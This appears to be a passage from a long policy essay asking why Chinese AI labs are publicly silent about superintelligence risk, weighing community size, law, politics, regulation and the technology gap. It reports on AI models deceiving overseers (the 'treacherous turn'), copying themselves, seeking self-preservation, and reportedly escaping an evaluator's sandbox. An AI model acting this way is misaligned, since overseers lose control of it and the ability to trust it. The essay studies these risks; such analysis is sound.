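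However, the people Corvino spoke to were worried about corruption. In the Guo Meimei scandal of 2011, a young woman who claimed a connection with the Red Cross showed off her luxury cars and handbags online. Corvino lists this among many scandals that badly damaged confidence in major charities. Someone who stops giving because an official might steal the money still wants it to reach the poor. Effective altruists might have appealed to such people, since they started out by checking what charities do with donations.

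Attitudes to charity have also changed faster than we would expect if Chinese culture had a deep dislike of altruism. Charities expanded rapidly after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, and ChinaFile's *Chinese Civil Society in 2018* (2018) described the appetite for giving as growing "by leaps and bounds". The survey ranking isn't independent evidence of culture either, because it measures things like donating and volunteering, and people do less of both where it's difficult to set up a charity.

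The Chinese readers who commented on these ideas don't sound especially hostile. The magazine interview about AI safety reportedly drew only positive comments on WeChat. The Chinese national who replied to Todd accepted that language and culture were barriers, but the specific obstacle they named was the police. These samples are small and unrepresentative, and readers who found the subject ridiculous may not have bothered to comment.

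National averages don't matter much to a movement this small. If one Chinese person in a million became an effective altruist, there would be about 1,400 of them, which is plenty for a community in Beijing and another in Shanghai, even if everyone else distrusted the movement.

Culture probably affects how people should present AI safety more than whether anyone will work on it. Lao Mein himself noticed that many bright students and recently laid-off researchers were eager to get into the "next big thing", and wondered whether AI safety could attract them. Many Western researchers also came to the field for an interesting problem and a good salary. One commenter on Todd's post suggested trying outreach in Taiwan first, which would have been a decent test, since Taiwan is culturally close to the mainland but doesn't have its laws.

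### What if only the law changed, or only the money?

If the law kept these communities small, politics and the small communities may both explain the labs' silence, with the communities as an intermediate cause. Beijing restricts foreign charities because it worries about foreign influence. On this account, Chinese groups that worry about AI can't get foreign money, so few people can make a living working on the problem, and labs hear from few people who expect them to talk about superintelligence.

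The two explanations overlap only partly, however, because politics can also silence labs directly and the communities may be small for other reasons too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lab makes ten fewer statements about superintelligence than a similar Western lab. Four are missing because its leaders fear the government's reaction, and six because there is no community. Suppose also that the law accounts for four of those six, and the absence of an interested billionaire for the other two. The lack of a community then explains six of the missing statements, and politics explains eight (four directly and four through the lack of a community). The total is 14 rather than ten because four statements count towards both. Politics matters more in this example, but the lack of a community still matters.

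If Beijing let foreign charities fund Chinese groups freely, and nothing else changed, Western donors could send 2 per cent of the lowest figure in Corvino's estimate, or $5 million a year. At $50,000 a job, that would pay for 100 people, far more than the handful of positions he counts now. (The 2 per cent and the $50,000 are both invented numbers.) But Western donors might hesitate. A Human Rights Foundation press release that also discusses mass detention in Xinjiang publicised 17 cases in which a Chinese AI institute called SAIRI acknowledged funding from American public bodies. A private foundation could expect similar attention. And if an American-funded group criticised DeepSeek, Chinese officials and newspapers could easily portray the group as part of an American plot.

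Corvino doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for worrying about AI. So the communities might not benefit if the Party came to fear superintelligence. It could still distrust foreign charities and give all the safety work to state laboratories.

A change in funding alone is more plausible. Under current law, a Chinese billionaire could start spending $20 million a year on AI safety by paying for doctoral students, university labs and a few independent groups. This would give graduates the "real" jobs they lack. It would be less likely to produce campaigners who publicly embarrass companies, because every charity needs officials to register it and has to answer to them each year. Some criticism is still possible. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia publicly compares AI models and rates those from OpenAI and Anthropic as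 safer than their Chinese competitors.

A billionaire might not need a charity to reach a lab's founder. Thiel and Tallinn got access to the founders of Western labs by investing in their companies. The Charity Law and the Overseas NGO Law don't stop a rich person in Hangzhou from investing in a local AI company and regularly asking its founder how he plans to keep control of a superintelligence. Nobody is known to have done this at a leading Chinese lab, and the two laws can't be the reason.

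## Do the ideas reach Chinese AI researchers without the communities?

The ideas have been reaching Chinese AI researchers without the communities for years. Chinese scientists were borrowing from Bostrom by 2021, and Chinese articles about Western essays on superintelligence now have a large audience. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the labs' silence. The small size of the communities could still explain it, but only if communities give labs something besides information.

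### Four Western essays in Chinese

The best evidence on what Chinese readers see comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026). Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, analysed 61 mainland Chinese media sources that discuss four recent Western essays predicting superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Written by | Main subject | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
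|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping America ahead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A race between the US and China to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
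| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

The originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The best coverage came from AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts with millions of followers each. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after he published it, and called him "gentle and elegant". State media published much less about the sources, although the state-owned outlet The Paper covered two of the essays. Some of the interest had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.

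Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' arguments. He describes the general pattern as serious and sympathetic, but we can't tell from a neutral summary whether its writer agreed with the essays. Most writers apparently didn't feel a need to dismiss them as nonsense or American propaganda. A few readers were clearly convinced, including a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

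Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the US and China, a central theme of all four essays. Sixty per cent of those covering "AI 2027" mentioned it, but only 18 per cent of those covering Amodei's essay, which treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities" in its translation, and AI Era cut everything about China from its timeline of "AI 2027". Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices without instructions from the state, since some sources discussed China openly. The writers and editors may also have thought that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

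These cuts mostly leave the arguments about losing control of AI intact. An engineer who read the Wall Street News translation could still learn why Amodei considers the technology dangerous. Readers of the shortened "AI 2027" lost more, because the missing race helps explain why anyone in the scenario would hurry. The professor who told Labenz that people found "AI 2027" too political to read was probably describing a small circle, since many people read about it, some in a version without the politics.

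Duff suggests that Chinese technology commentators may influence key employees at AI companies, but he counted only articles and views, which don't show what people inside the labs think. A million views could include most of DeepSeek's staff or very few of them, and someone who opens an article may not finish it. He also looked for articles about these four essays, so the study doesn't show how much attention the essays got compared with other AI news.

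Many Chinese researchers probably know the arguments even without the communities. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes younger Chinese researchers as "amply plugged into" the debate on X and other international platforms.

### Scientists who had read Bostrom

*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to respond to the security risks of AGI. Two of its seven co-authors, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, were senior computer scientists. The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and may stop once it becomes more capable than they are. It concludes that how an AGI behaves early in its development is not a reliable guide to how it will behave later. If that's right, even a lab that tests its models carefully could be badly wrong about a much stronger one.

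The co-authors also went through four ways Bostrom considers of giving an AI safe motives:

- People can specify rules or goals directly.
- They can build an AI with modest ambitions.
- They can start with a mind that already has good motives and make it smarter.
- They can have the AI work out suitable rules for itself.

The paper explains that the first is harder than it sounds, because an AI told to keep people smiling might make them happy or might just stimulate their facial muscles. The co-authors also cited Amodei's "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a book by Max Tegmark, and warned that if AI set off an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" (quoted in English in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024).

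The ideas had reached China by 2021 but hadn't spread very far. That year, a group of Chinese scientists made the central Western argument in a Chinese engineering journal, two years before Hinton changed his mind. But they complained that Chinese universities and companies were busy developing AI and rarely paid attention to AGI safety.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that AI should remain uncertain about what people want, also has a Chinese edition. A translation is weak evidence by itself, since we don't know who read it. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) weighs proposals that include the current Western ideas of "scientist AI" and superalignment, the attempt to align systems smarter than people. Its abstract appears on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai.

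Three senior scientists show what Chinese researchers have done with such ideas. In his 2015 article, Huang hoped a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted it might be a devil. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He later said the right response to danger was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear.

Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a 45-degree line. He introduced this idea soon after METR published a similar graph, and may have got it from there. In his proposed roadmap to safe AGI, a model keeps revising its understanding of human values, which resembles Russell's approach. But several of the roadmap's steps, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors,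 are research goals that nobody has achieved.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, has worried about losing control of AI for longer than most. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unpredictable, not that they were deliberately evading control. But he has also said that we will lose control of machines if they become more intelligent than us, and that such machines should be restricted. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

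*What do Chinese scientists think* finds their concern reasonable but their arguments often vague. The 2021 paper, for example, calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then almost immediately says that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult. According to the newsletter, such views read as though they hadn't been tested in competitive debate on LessWrong. LessWrong is hardly a neutral standard of good reasoning, but its users would have quickly criticized that contradiction.

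We can't tell from these examples how common such views are. Wasil and Durgin found similar warnings from other Chinese experts, including Fang Binxing, who wrote in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". But they searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they don't claim their sample is representative. Their most useful example for judging what companies know is a 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI, because someone responsible for compliance at each major lab has presumably read it. It says providers should be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves.

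### What elite students believed in 2024

People can know an argument without accepting it. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. (Nick Corvino later wrote the ChinaTalk essay on safety funding.) They recruited students through online forums open only to each university's current students and paid them 3 to 20 yuan. The table compares some of their results with the American polls they cite, though the questions were worded differently and most of the American polls were about a year older.

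| View | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| Support for a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 67% called it at least moderately likely |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |

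The students were much less worried than Americans about extinction, but they did have concerns about safety. About 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. When Corvino and Li asked which risks of AI concerned them most, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy. Misaligned AI came last in a list of possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last in a similar poll.

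This is decent evidence about what students at two universities believed, but not about what they had read. The 64 per cent who disagreed that AI could threaten the human race may never have come across the argument, or may have found it silly. Tsinghua students said they were more familiar with AI than Peking University students did, yet they were less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence. The students also had to give a WeChat ID to get paid, which may have encouraged safe answers to the questions about government. April 2024 is also a long time ago in AI, and some of these students have since joined labs and watched models do work they used to do themselves.

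### Liu Shengyu's essay

Liu Shengyu entered Peking University in 2021 and joined DeepSeek in April 2025, according to 龙 in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》*. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model's individual calculations run fast, and he wrote the main attention kernel for DeepSeek V4.1. His September 2026 essay, whose title means roughly "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday", reached the top of Zhihu's trending list.

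Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. His own work speeds this up, because faster kernels help DeepSeek train better models. He considered what would happen if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, and decided that other companies' models would end his career anyway. He wrote that when everyone is so determined to destroy themselves, he has to join the arms race too. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026) presents this as resignation to a race that would continue without him.

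Western lab leaders give a very similar explanation for building something they fear. But in Liu's worst case, people still control the AI. He imagines one future of shared abundance and another like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies keep the best AI and everyone else gets much weaker versions. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. His solution is to give everyone cheap, open access to the best models, which is why he stays at DeepSeek.

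Liu wondered whether AI would be able to improve itself within a few years, but he didn't argue that it might then escape human control. In a clarification he posted the next day, according to SBS's *중 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점*, he said that these were his personal views and not DeepSeek's, named recursive self-improvement among the advances to come, and called himself optimistic about what future AI would be able to do. He had evidently thought about superhuman AI and racing, but he feared Anthropic more than the AI itself.

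OpenAI's founders also favoured openness in 2015, and Scott Alexander objected that if people can't control a superintelligent system, giving everyone a copy makes things worse. ChinaTalk found overwhelming support for Liu in the comments on his blog and on the sites where Chinese technologists gather. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

Chinese AI researchers' distrust of the people warning about AI may matter more than any lack of information. Irene Zhang, who wrote the ChinaTalk article, recalls explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years and read machine learning papers. She told him that Amodei believes in democracy, thinks AI will bring enormous power, and therefore wants export controls against China. The man found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts tend to look for commercial or anti-Chinese motives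 because they underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold such beliefs. People who have spent years arguing with Anthropic's staff at parties in Berkeley may disagree with them, but rarely doubt that their fear is sincere.

The friendly coverage of Amodei's essay in January may have contributed to the anger in September. Readers who saw a version without the passage on the Party could easily have thought that he was worried for everyone. Nobody has tested this, and some Chinese coverage did include the passage.

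### Does knowing the argument make people worry?

The ideas may reach Chinese AI researchers a little without the communities, though nobody has shown that they do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. It asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with statements about the risks of AI.

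One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of an AI to seek things such as self-preservation whatever its final goal. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The gap looks larger on whether we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Fifteen per cent of people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than humans) agreed that we can, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

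Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the worry may come first, since people who are already worried have a good reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. They know the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. He doesn't break down the results by country, so they aren't direct evidence about China.

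He also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages at random, including one by Russell, one from "Situational Awareness", and an ordinary news story that didn't mention AGI. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed anything but a large effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a million Chinese views of "AI 2027" produced many worried engineers. Most people in the West who come to work on AI safety have had much more exposure to its ideas than five minutes of reading.

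### From knowing an idea to acting on it

Most of the experts Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. If typical researchers at Western labs know as little about it, widespread knowledge of the literature doesn't explain why those labs started talking about superintelligence. A few influential people there, with friends who agreed with them, may have been enough to start the discussion.

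An engineer at a Chinese lab might read Amodei in translation and become convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone. That engineer would have far fewer ways to act on the idea than one in San Francisco, who could test it on colleagues who had thought about it for years, move to a safety team, or apply to a funded outside group. If her company ignored the problem, the San Francisco engineer could also sign a letter with a thousand other people.

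Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, in the same month as Liu's essay, shows how this pressure works. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and his post got more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A company can't easily dismiss someone who quits as a crank when a senior colleague agrees with him in public. But Coxon also spoke in a country where the press could repeat his claims without worrying about censors.

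Huang Tiejun is an example of someone who knows about the risks but hasn't acted on them. He has said that we should invest as much in responding to the risks as in development, yet *What do Chinese scientists think* observes that the Beijing Academy, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen began discussing the subject publicly much later, but his laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. For that he needed a budget, staff and the authority to decide what they worked on, rather than effective altruists or rationalists. The founder of a Chinese AI company also has the necessary budget, staff and authority.

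The reaction to Liu's essay suggests that Chinese AI engineers also have a community. They have colleagues, online forums and a cause, which is to keep powerful AI open and out of the hands of a few American companies. If a Chinese lab closed its models, its own staff would probably object, but there is much less sign that they would object if it had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

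## Do politics, regulation or the technology gap explain the silence better?

Politics, regulation and the technology gap explain different parts of the silence. Regulation and political caution explain fairly well why Chinese labs publish little of the safety testing they do. The technology gap better explains why their founders don't warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, since some Chinese engineers give that reason themselves when reporters ask. But people in the West were warning about superintelligence when they were much further from building it than Chinese labs are now, so the gap can't be enough by itself.

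We can tell the explanations apart only in cases where they predict different things. If small existential-risk communities keep the labs quiet, the labs should stay quiet until those communities grow, whatever Beijing says and however good Chinese models become. Under the rival explanations, a change in politics, regulation or the technology gap would get the labs talking even if the communities stayed small.

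### Political caution

Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, according to Mint (2026). Silence is therefore much safer for Chinese AI labs. A founder who called AI a threat to humanity would be arguing against a national priority, and a company that published an alarming test result would create a problem for officials, who might have preferred to hear about it in private.

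DeepSeek seems to have chosen silence in 2025, when it reportedly tested its models for "frontier risks" and published nothing. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, add that the evaluation covered risks to public safety and social stability, but that its scope and timing remain unknown. If DeepSeek found nothing alarming, it had little to hide. The experts they cite say official wariness about AI makes companies discreet because they don't want to damage market confidence, which is partly a commercial motive.

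At about the same time, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study that singled out DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight. So a Chinese institution could publicly connect a famous Chinese company with loss of control, though the company may still have felt unable to make that connection itself.

Z.ai's vulnerability ledger is better evidence, because the lab published and then stopped. The ledger listed software flaws that the company's GLM-5.3 model had found, all of which Z.ai claimed were already public. Colville reports that Z.ai later removed the ledger and now states on its website that future findings will go to state databases. He concludes that labs can disclose only what the government allows. Z.ai had published the ledger voluntarily, so a shortage of people who expect openness can't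 explain its removal.

However, hackers and spies can exploit software flaws, so almost any government would want some say over who hears about them first, and China regulates how companies disclose them. A plan for keeping control of a superintelligence wouldn't help anyone attack a bank, and no comparable rule seems to cover such plans. Colville also doesn't mention an official order to take the ledger down.

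Caution would probably matter most after a serious accident. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, expects Beijing to withhold information about what happened, as it did with Covid-19, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A 2025 regulation already requires companies, whether developers or victims, to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Hugging Face told the public when it was a victim, but a Chinese company might not.

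If political caution keeps labs quiet, they should start talking about superintelligence safety once senior officials do, and in similar words, even if existential-risk communities don't grow. The main objection to this explanation is that other people in China already talk about superintelligence without obvious punishment. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have both warned of human extinction. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University issued a report on risk in the age of superintelligence at the government-backed World AI Conference.

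Professors may have more freedom than founders to talk about AI's dangers. Advising the state on dangers is part of a senior scientist's job, whereas a founder who talks about them invites officials to inspect his company. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, notes in its discussion of Chinese regulation that AI labs haven't suffered anything like the crackdowns on Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, the ride-hailing company Didi or the education technology industry. But people at Alibaba will remember what happened to Ma even without a new crackdown.

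### Labs already answer to a regulator

Chinese labs privately tell the government a lot about their models. In the same discussion, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that before releasing a model to the public, a company submits filings and test results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also gives officials accounts so they can try the model, though historically it hasn't had to hand over the weights.

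Sheehan says that companies spend the vast majority of this effort on content the censors care about, such as politics and social issues. The tests didn't cover hacking when he spoke, let alone loss of control. He expected officials to add cyber tests soon, since they had just made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code.

This could make a lab quiet without anyone intending it. A Western lab that wants to reassure people about its most dangerous models has mostly had to publish documents that customers, journalists and politicians can read. A Chinese lab has to satisfy the regulator, and publishing a plan for superintelligence doesn't help with that. It might even prompt an official to ask about something the required filing doesn't cover.

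Chinese companies pay attention when a rule affects them. In 2023 some held back new models for three to six months while officials worked out the rules for generative AI, and CNA notes that they released several major products once the rules took effect that August. In 2026 Beijing introduced rules for companion chatbots. Samm Sacks writes in a November 2026 column for Al Bayan that some companies responded by pulling their AI agents from app stores.

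If regulation explains the silence, labs will do more work on loss of control when the regulator asks for it, but will report the results only in regulatory filings. Regulators may already be starting to ask. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. If small communities explain the silence instead, there is no reason to expect a sharp increase in unpublished testing while those communities stay small.

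But filing rules don't stop a lab from also publishing. A company that has prepared thousands of test questions for the regulator could write ten pages about superintelligence in a week. American law doesn't explain why Western labs publish, either. Colville points out that no comprehensive federal rule required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the public about their agents' break-ins. Regulation explains why a Chinese lab doesn't need to publish a plan, but not why Western labs want to.

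DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is also hard to explain on this account. If only filings mattered, DeepSeek would have had no reason to publish its conditions for releasing model weights, unless officials had privately encouraged it to.

### The technology gap

Mint reports that the apocalypse feels like a "first-world problem" to some engineers at China's top labs, who say they still trail American labs by months or more. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the same reporters that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. She also said that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating AI's effects on society, which seems to fit the community explanation better than the technology gap.

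Kyle Chan offers a more specific explanation. The American fear is of a takeoff, in which AI recursively improves itself faster than people can follow. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but Chan says their limited computing power makes them think takeoff is a long way off. They therefore see little reason to slow down, and good reason to hurry because they are behind.

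A lab that is behind can also leave the problem to others. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect American labs to deal with the hard parts of alignment and security, and think they can build on the results. If he's right, a lab could believe in superintelligence, accept that it might be dangerous, and still have no plan of its own. This is risky, because the Americans might fail, keep what they learn secret, or find methods that don't work on a Chinese model.

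#### Does AGI need a body?

Many Chinese scientists and founders also expect AGI to arrive by a slower route. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes a common view that human-level intelligence has to come from acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, set it out as a loop:

1. Build a "brain" that can handle language and images and make judgements about the physical world.
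2. Give it hands and feet, so that it can predict what will happen and then act.
3. Use the results of its actions to train it again.

Software can copy itself and run thousands of experiments overnight, but a robot has to drop a cup to learn what happens when it does. So someone who thinks AGI needs robots will expect more warning. Qian suggests that this view is popular partly because it suits China, which has a huge manufacturing industry but too few advanced chips. If physical experience matters more than computing power, the shortage of chips is less of a handicap.

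The theory explains the silence less well than it first seems to. The labs disagree about whether AI needs a body. Qian finds no clear interest in robots at DeepSeek, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central despite Zhang Peng's loop. More importantly, some of the people who think AI needs a body are among the most worried about it in China. Andrew Yao, who calls work on robots crucial, said in Shanghai that we'll be "eliminated" if we do nothing. Zhang Bo, who expects AGI to end with machines that act in the physical world, has warned for years about losing control of them.

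Labs can also pursue the faster route without talking about it, so their silence about takeoff isn't good evidence that nobody is working towards one. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. Both results are self-reported, but Qian says that by most technical readings they were attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used the term.

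#### What if the gap closes?

If the technology gap explains the silence, labs should talk more as they catch up, and the strongest lab should talk first. This is getting easier to test. In August 2026 Z.ai said it had matched Claude Mythos at finding security flaws. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that in November a new Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from its training. But a benchmark measures only one skill, and these models could still be well behind at AI research.

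Chinese models are also starting to behave in ways that alarm people at American labs. CNA reports that researchers said Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August. Colville later wrote that no outside evaluator had caught a Chinese model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox, so this one may not have been properly secured. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident.

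Tang Jie fits the prediction fairly well. In July he told Z.ai's employees that the company would spend two years on AI that improves itself, a project he called "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. By November he was speaking publicly about risks to human oversight. Moonshot fits badly so far, because its model came close to Mythos 5 but its founder hasn't said anything similar.

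The West's history is the biggest problem for the technology-gap explanation. Altman warned in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI could end humanity, and DeepMind's founders bargained over AGI safety even earlier. If being far from superintelligence kept people quiet, Altman and DeepMind's founders should have been the quietest.

Perhaps people start worrying about superintelligence either because people around them do or because they see what AI can do. Altman had friends who took the danger seriously, but he had not yet seen a frightening machine. Hinton had heard the arguments for years, and spoke out only after he saw what the machines could do. Most Chinese founders have had neither experience. If either might have led some of them to speak, their silence can't be attributed to the technology gap or the missing communities alone. Chinese labs could then start talking about superintelligence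 without any effective altruists, once one of their own models scares them badly enough.

### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

On 10 September 2026 a Chinese news site carried a Global Times report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates the report. Its headline used the phrase "doomsday warning", and its opening described the researchers' fears without mocking the researchers or accusing them of plotting against China.

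Two days later Dario Amodei published his call to pace AI development. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. The next day China Daily, also in an editorial, compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing who can join. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering".

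A news report and an editorial differ in tone, so the comparison is imperfect. But the fear of extinction was the same on the 10th as on the 13th, and Amodei had added a political programme. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and he wanted America to keep restricting China's access to chips. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Chinese readers could reasonably suspect political or commercial motives, and China Daily reasonably argued that a safety framework without China wouldn't be fully global.

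Schaefer thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Events on 14 September support her view. The ministry complained of fearmongering that day, while the Chinese internet regulator published an update to its safety framework that warned AI was increasingly capable of deceiving people.

This would make it risky for a Chinese founder to sound like Amodei. His colleagues might think he had fallen for American marketing, and officials might question his loyalty. If this explanation is right, Chinese labs will accept the same ideas from sources they trust, such as Hinton, the United Nations or the Party, and will be least receptive when a warning comes with a demand for chip controls. The small size of existential-risk communities would not explain why the messenger's nationality should matter so much.

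But we might expect distrust to produce arguments rather than silence. A Chinese founder who dislikes Anthropic could say that superintelligence is terribly dangerous and that reckless Americans are building it. Officials and Party writers have made similar arguments. After the attack on Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, blamed America's market-led approach and its low attention to safety. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models from Anthropic and OpenAI threatened Chinese infrastructure. A lab could have made such arguments at little political risk, but apparently none of the leading founders did.

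The labs were already quiet before September 2026, so the reaction to Amodei's essay can't have started the silence, though it may prolong it. Resentment of American chip controls is older than the essay, but it can hardly explain why a Chinese lab is reluctant to discuss what it would do with its own superintelligence.

### A habit of saying little in public

Some Chinese founders say little in public about any subject. Thompson notes that the public learned how committed DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is to AGI only from a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. Since Liang doesn't announce even his company's main goal, his silence about the risks of AI is weak evidence that he has no fears about them. Colville adds that many Chinese labs have no policy to protect whistleblowers, so their employees are less likely to voice concerns that founders don't.

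If the labs were silent out of general discretion, they would be about as quiet about their ambitions as about the dangers. This is true of Liang, but Alibaba's Eddie Wu and Z.ai's Tang have both spoken openly about aiming for superintelligence.

A commercial motive fits this pattern better than habit does. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told reporters that American labs publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. Investors who read about a model's dangerous capabilities also learn how capable it is. In China, she said, it is hard to get regulators and investors to accept a risky model. A founder there can therefore have a commercial reason to promise superintelligence but avoid explaining how it might go wrong.

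If Sun is right, a Chinese lab should become more open when it sells to customers who ask for safety documents, even if nobody on its staff has heard of effective altruism. But investors seem to tolerate some talk of danger. Z.ai announced its plan to spend heavily on self-training AI in September, and two months later Tang spoke publicly about the risks to oversight. Sun also describes an incentive to publish test results in America, which is different from an incentive to warn the public that the industry might kill them. Such a warning can attract regulators and protesters as well as investors.

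### What happened when Beijing raised the subject?

Chinese officials have discussed losing control of AI since at least 2024. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts prepare under the internet regulator's guidance and update every year. It isn't a law, but companies almost certainly know about it. If Chinese labs were quiet because the subject was forbidden, they should have spoken up once officials started discussing it.

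The official press went further in February 2026, when People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation with Zeng Yi about superintelligence. Zeng said that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback would probably fail with a superintelligence, and that a system that developed its own empathy and moral intuition would be safer. He thought it better to slow down a little than to rush humanity into a disaster it could never recover from. China Daily published the English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Seven months later the same publisher ridiculed Amodei's proposal to slow down.

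The table follows CNA and Mint on the framework, the agent policy and Xi's speech, Colville on Zeng's second article, and jacquesthibs on Qiushi.

| Date | Where it appeared | What it said about losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework, first version | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
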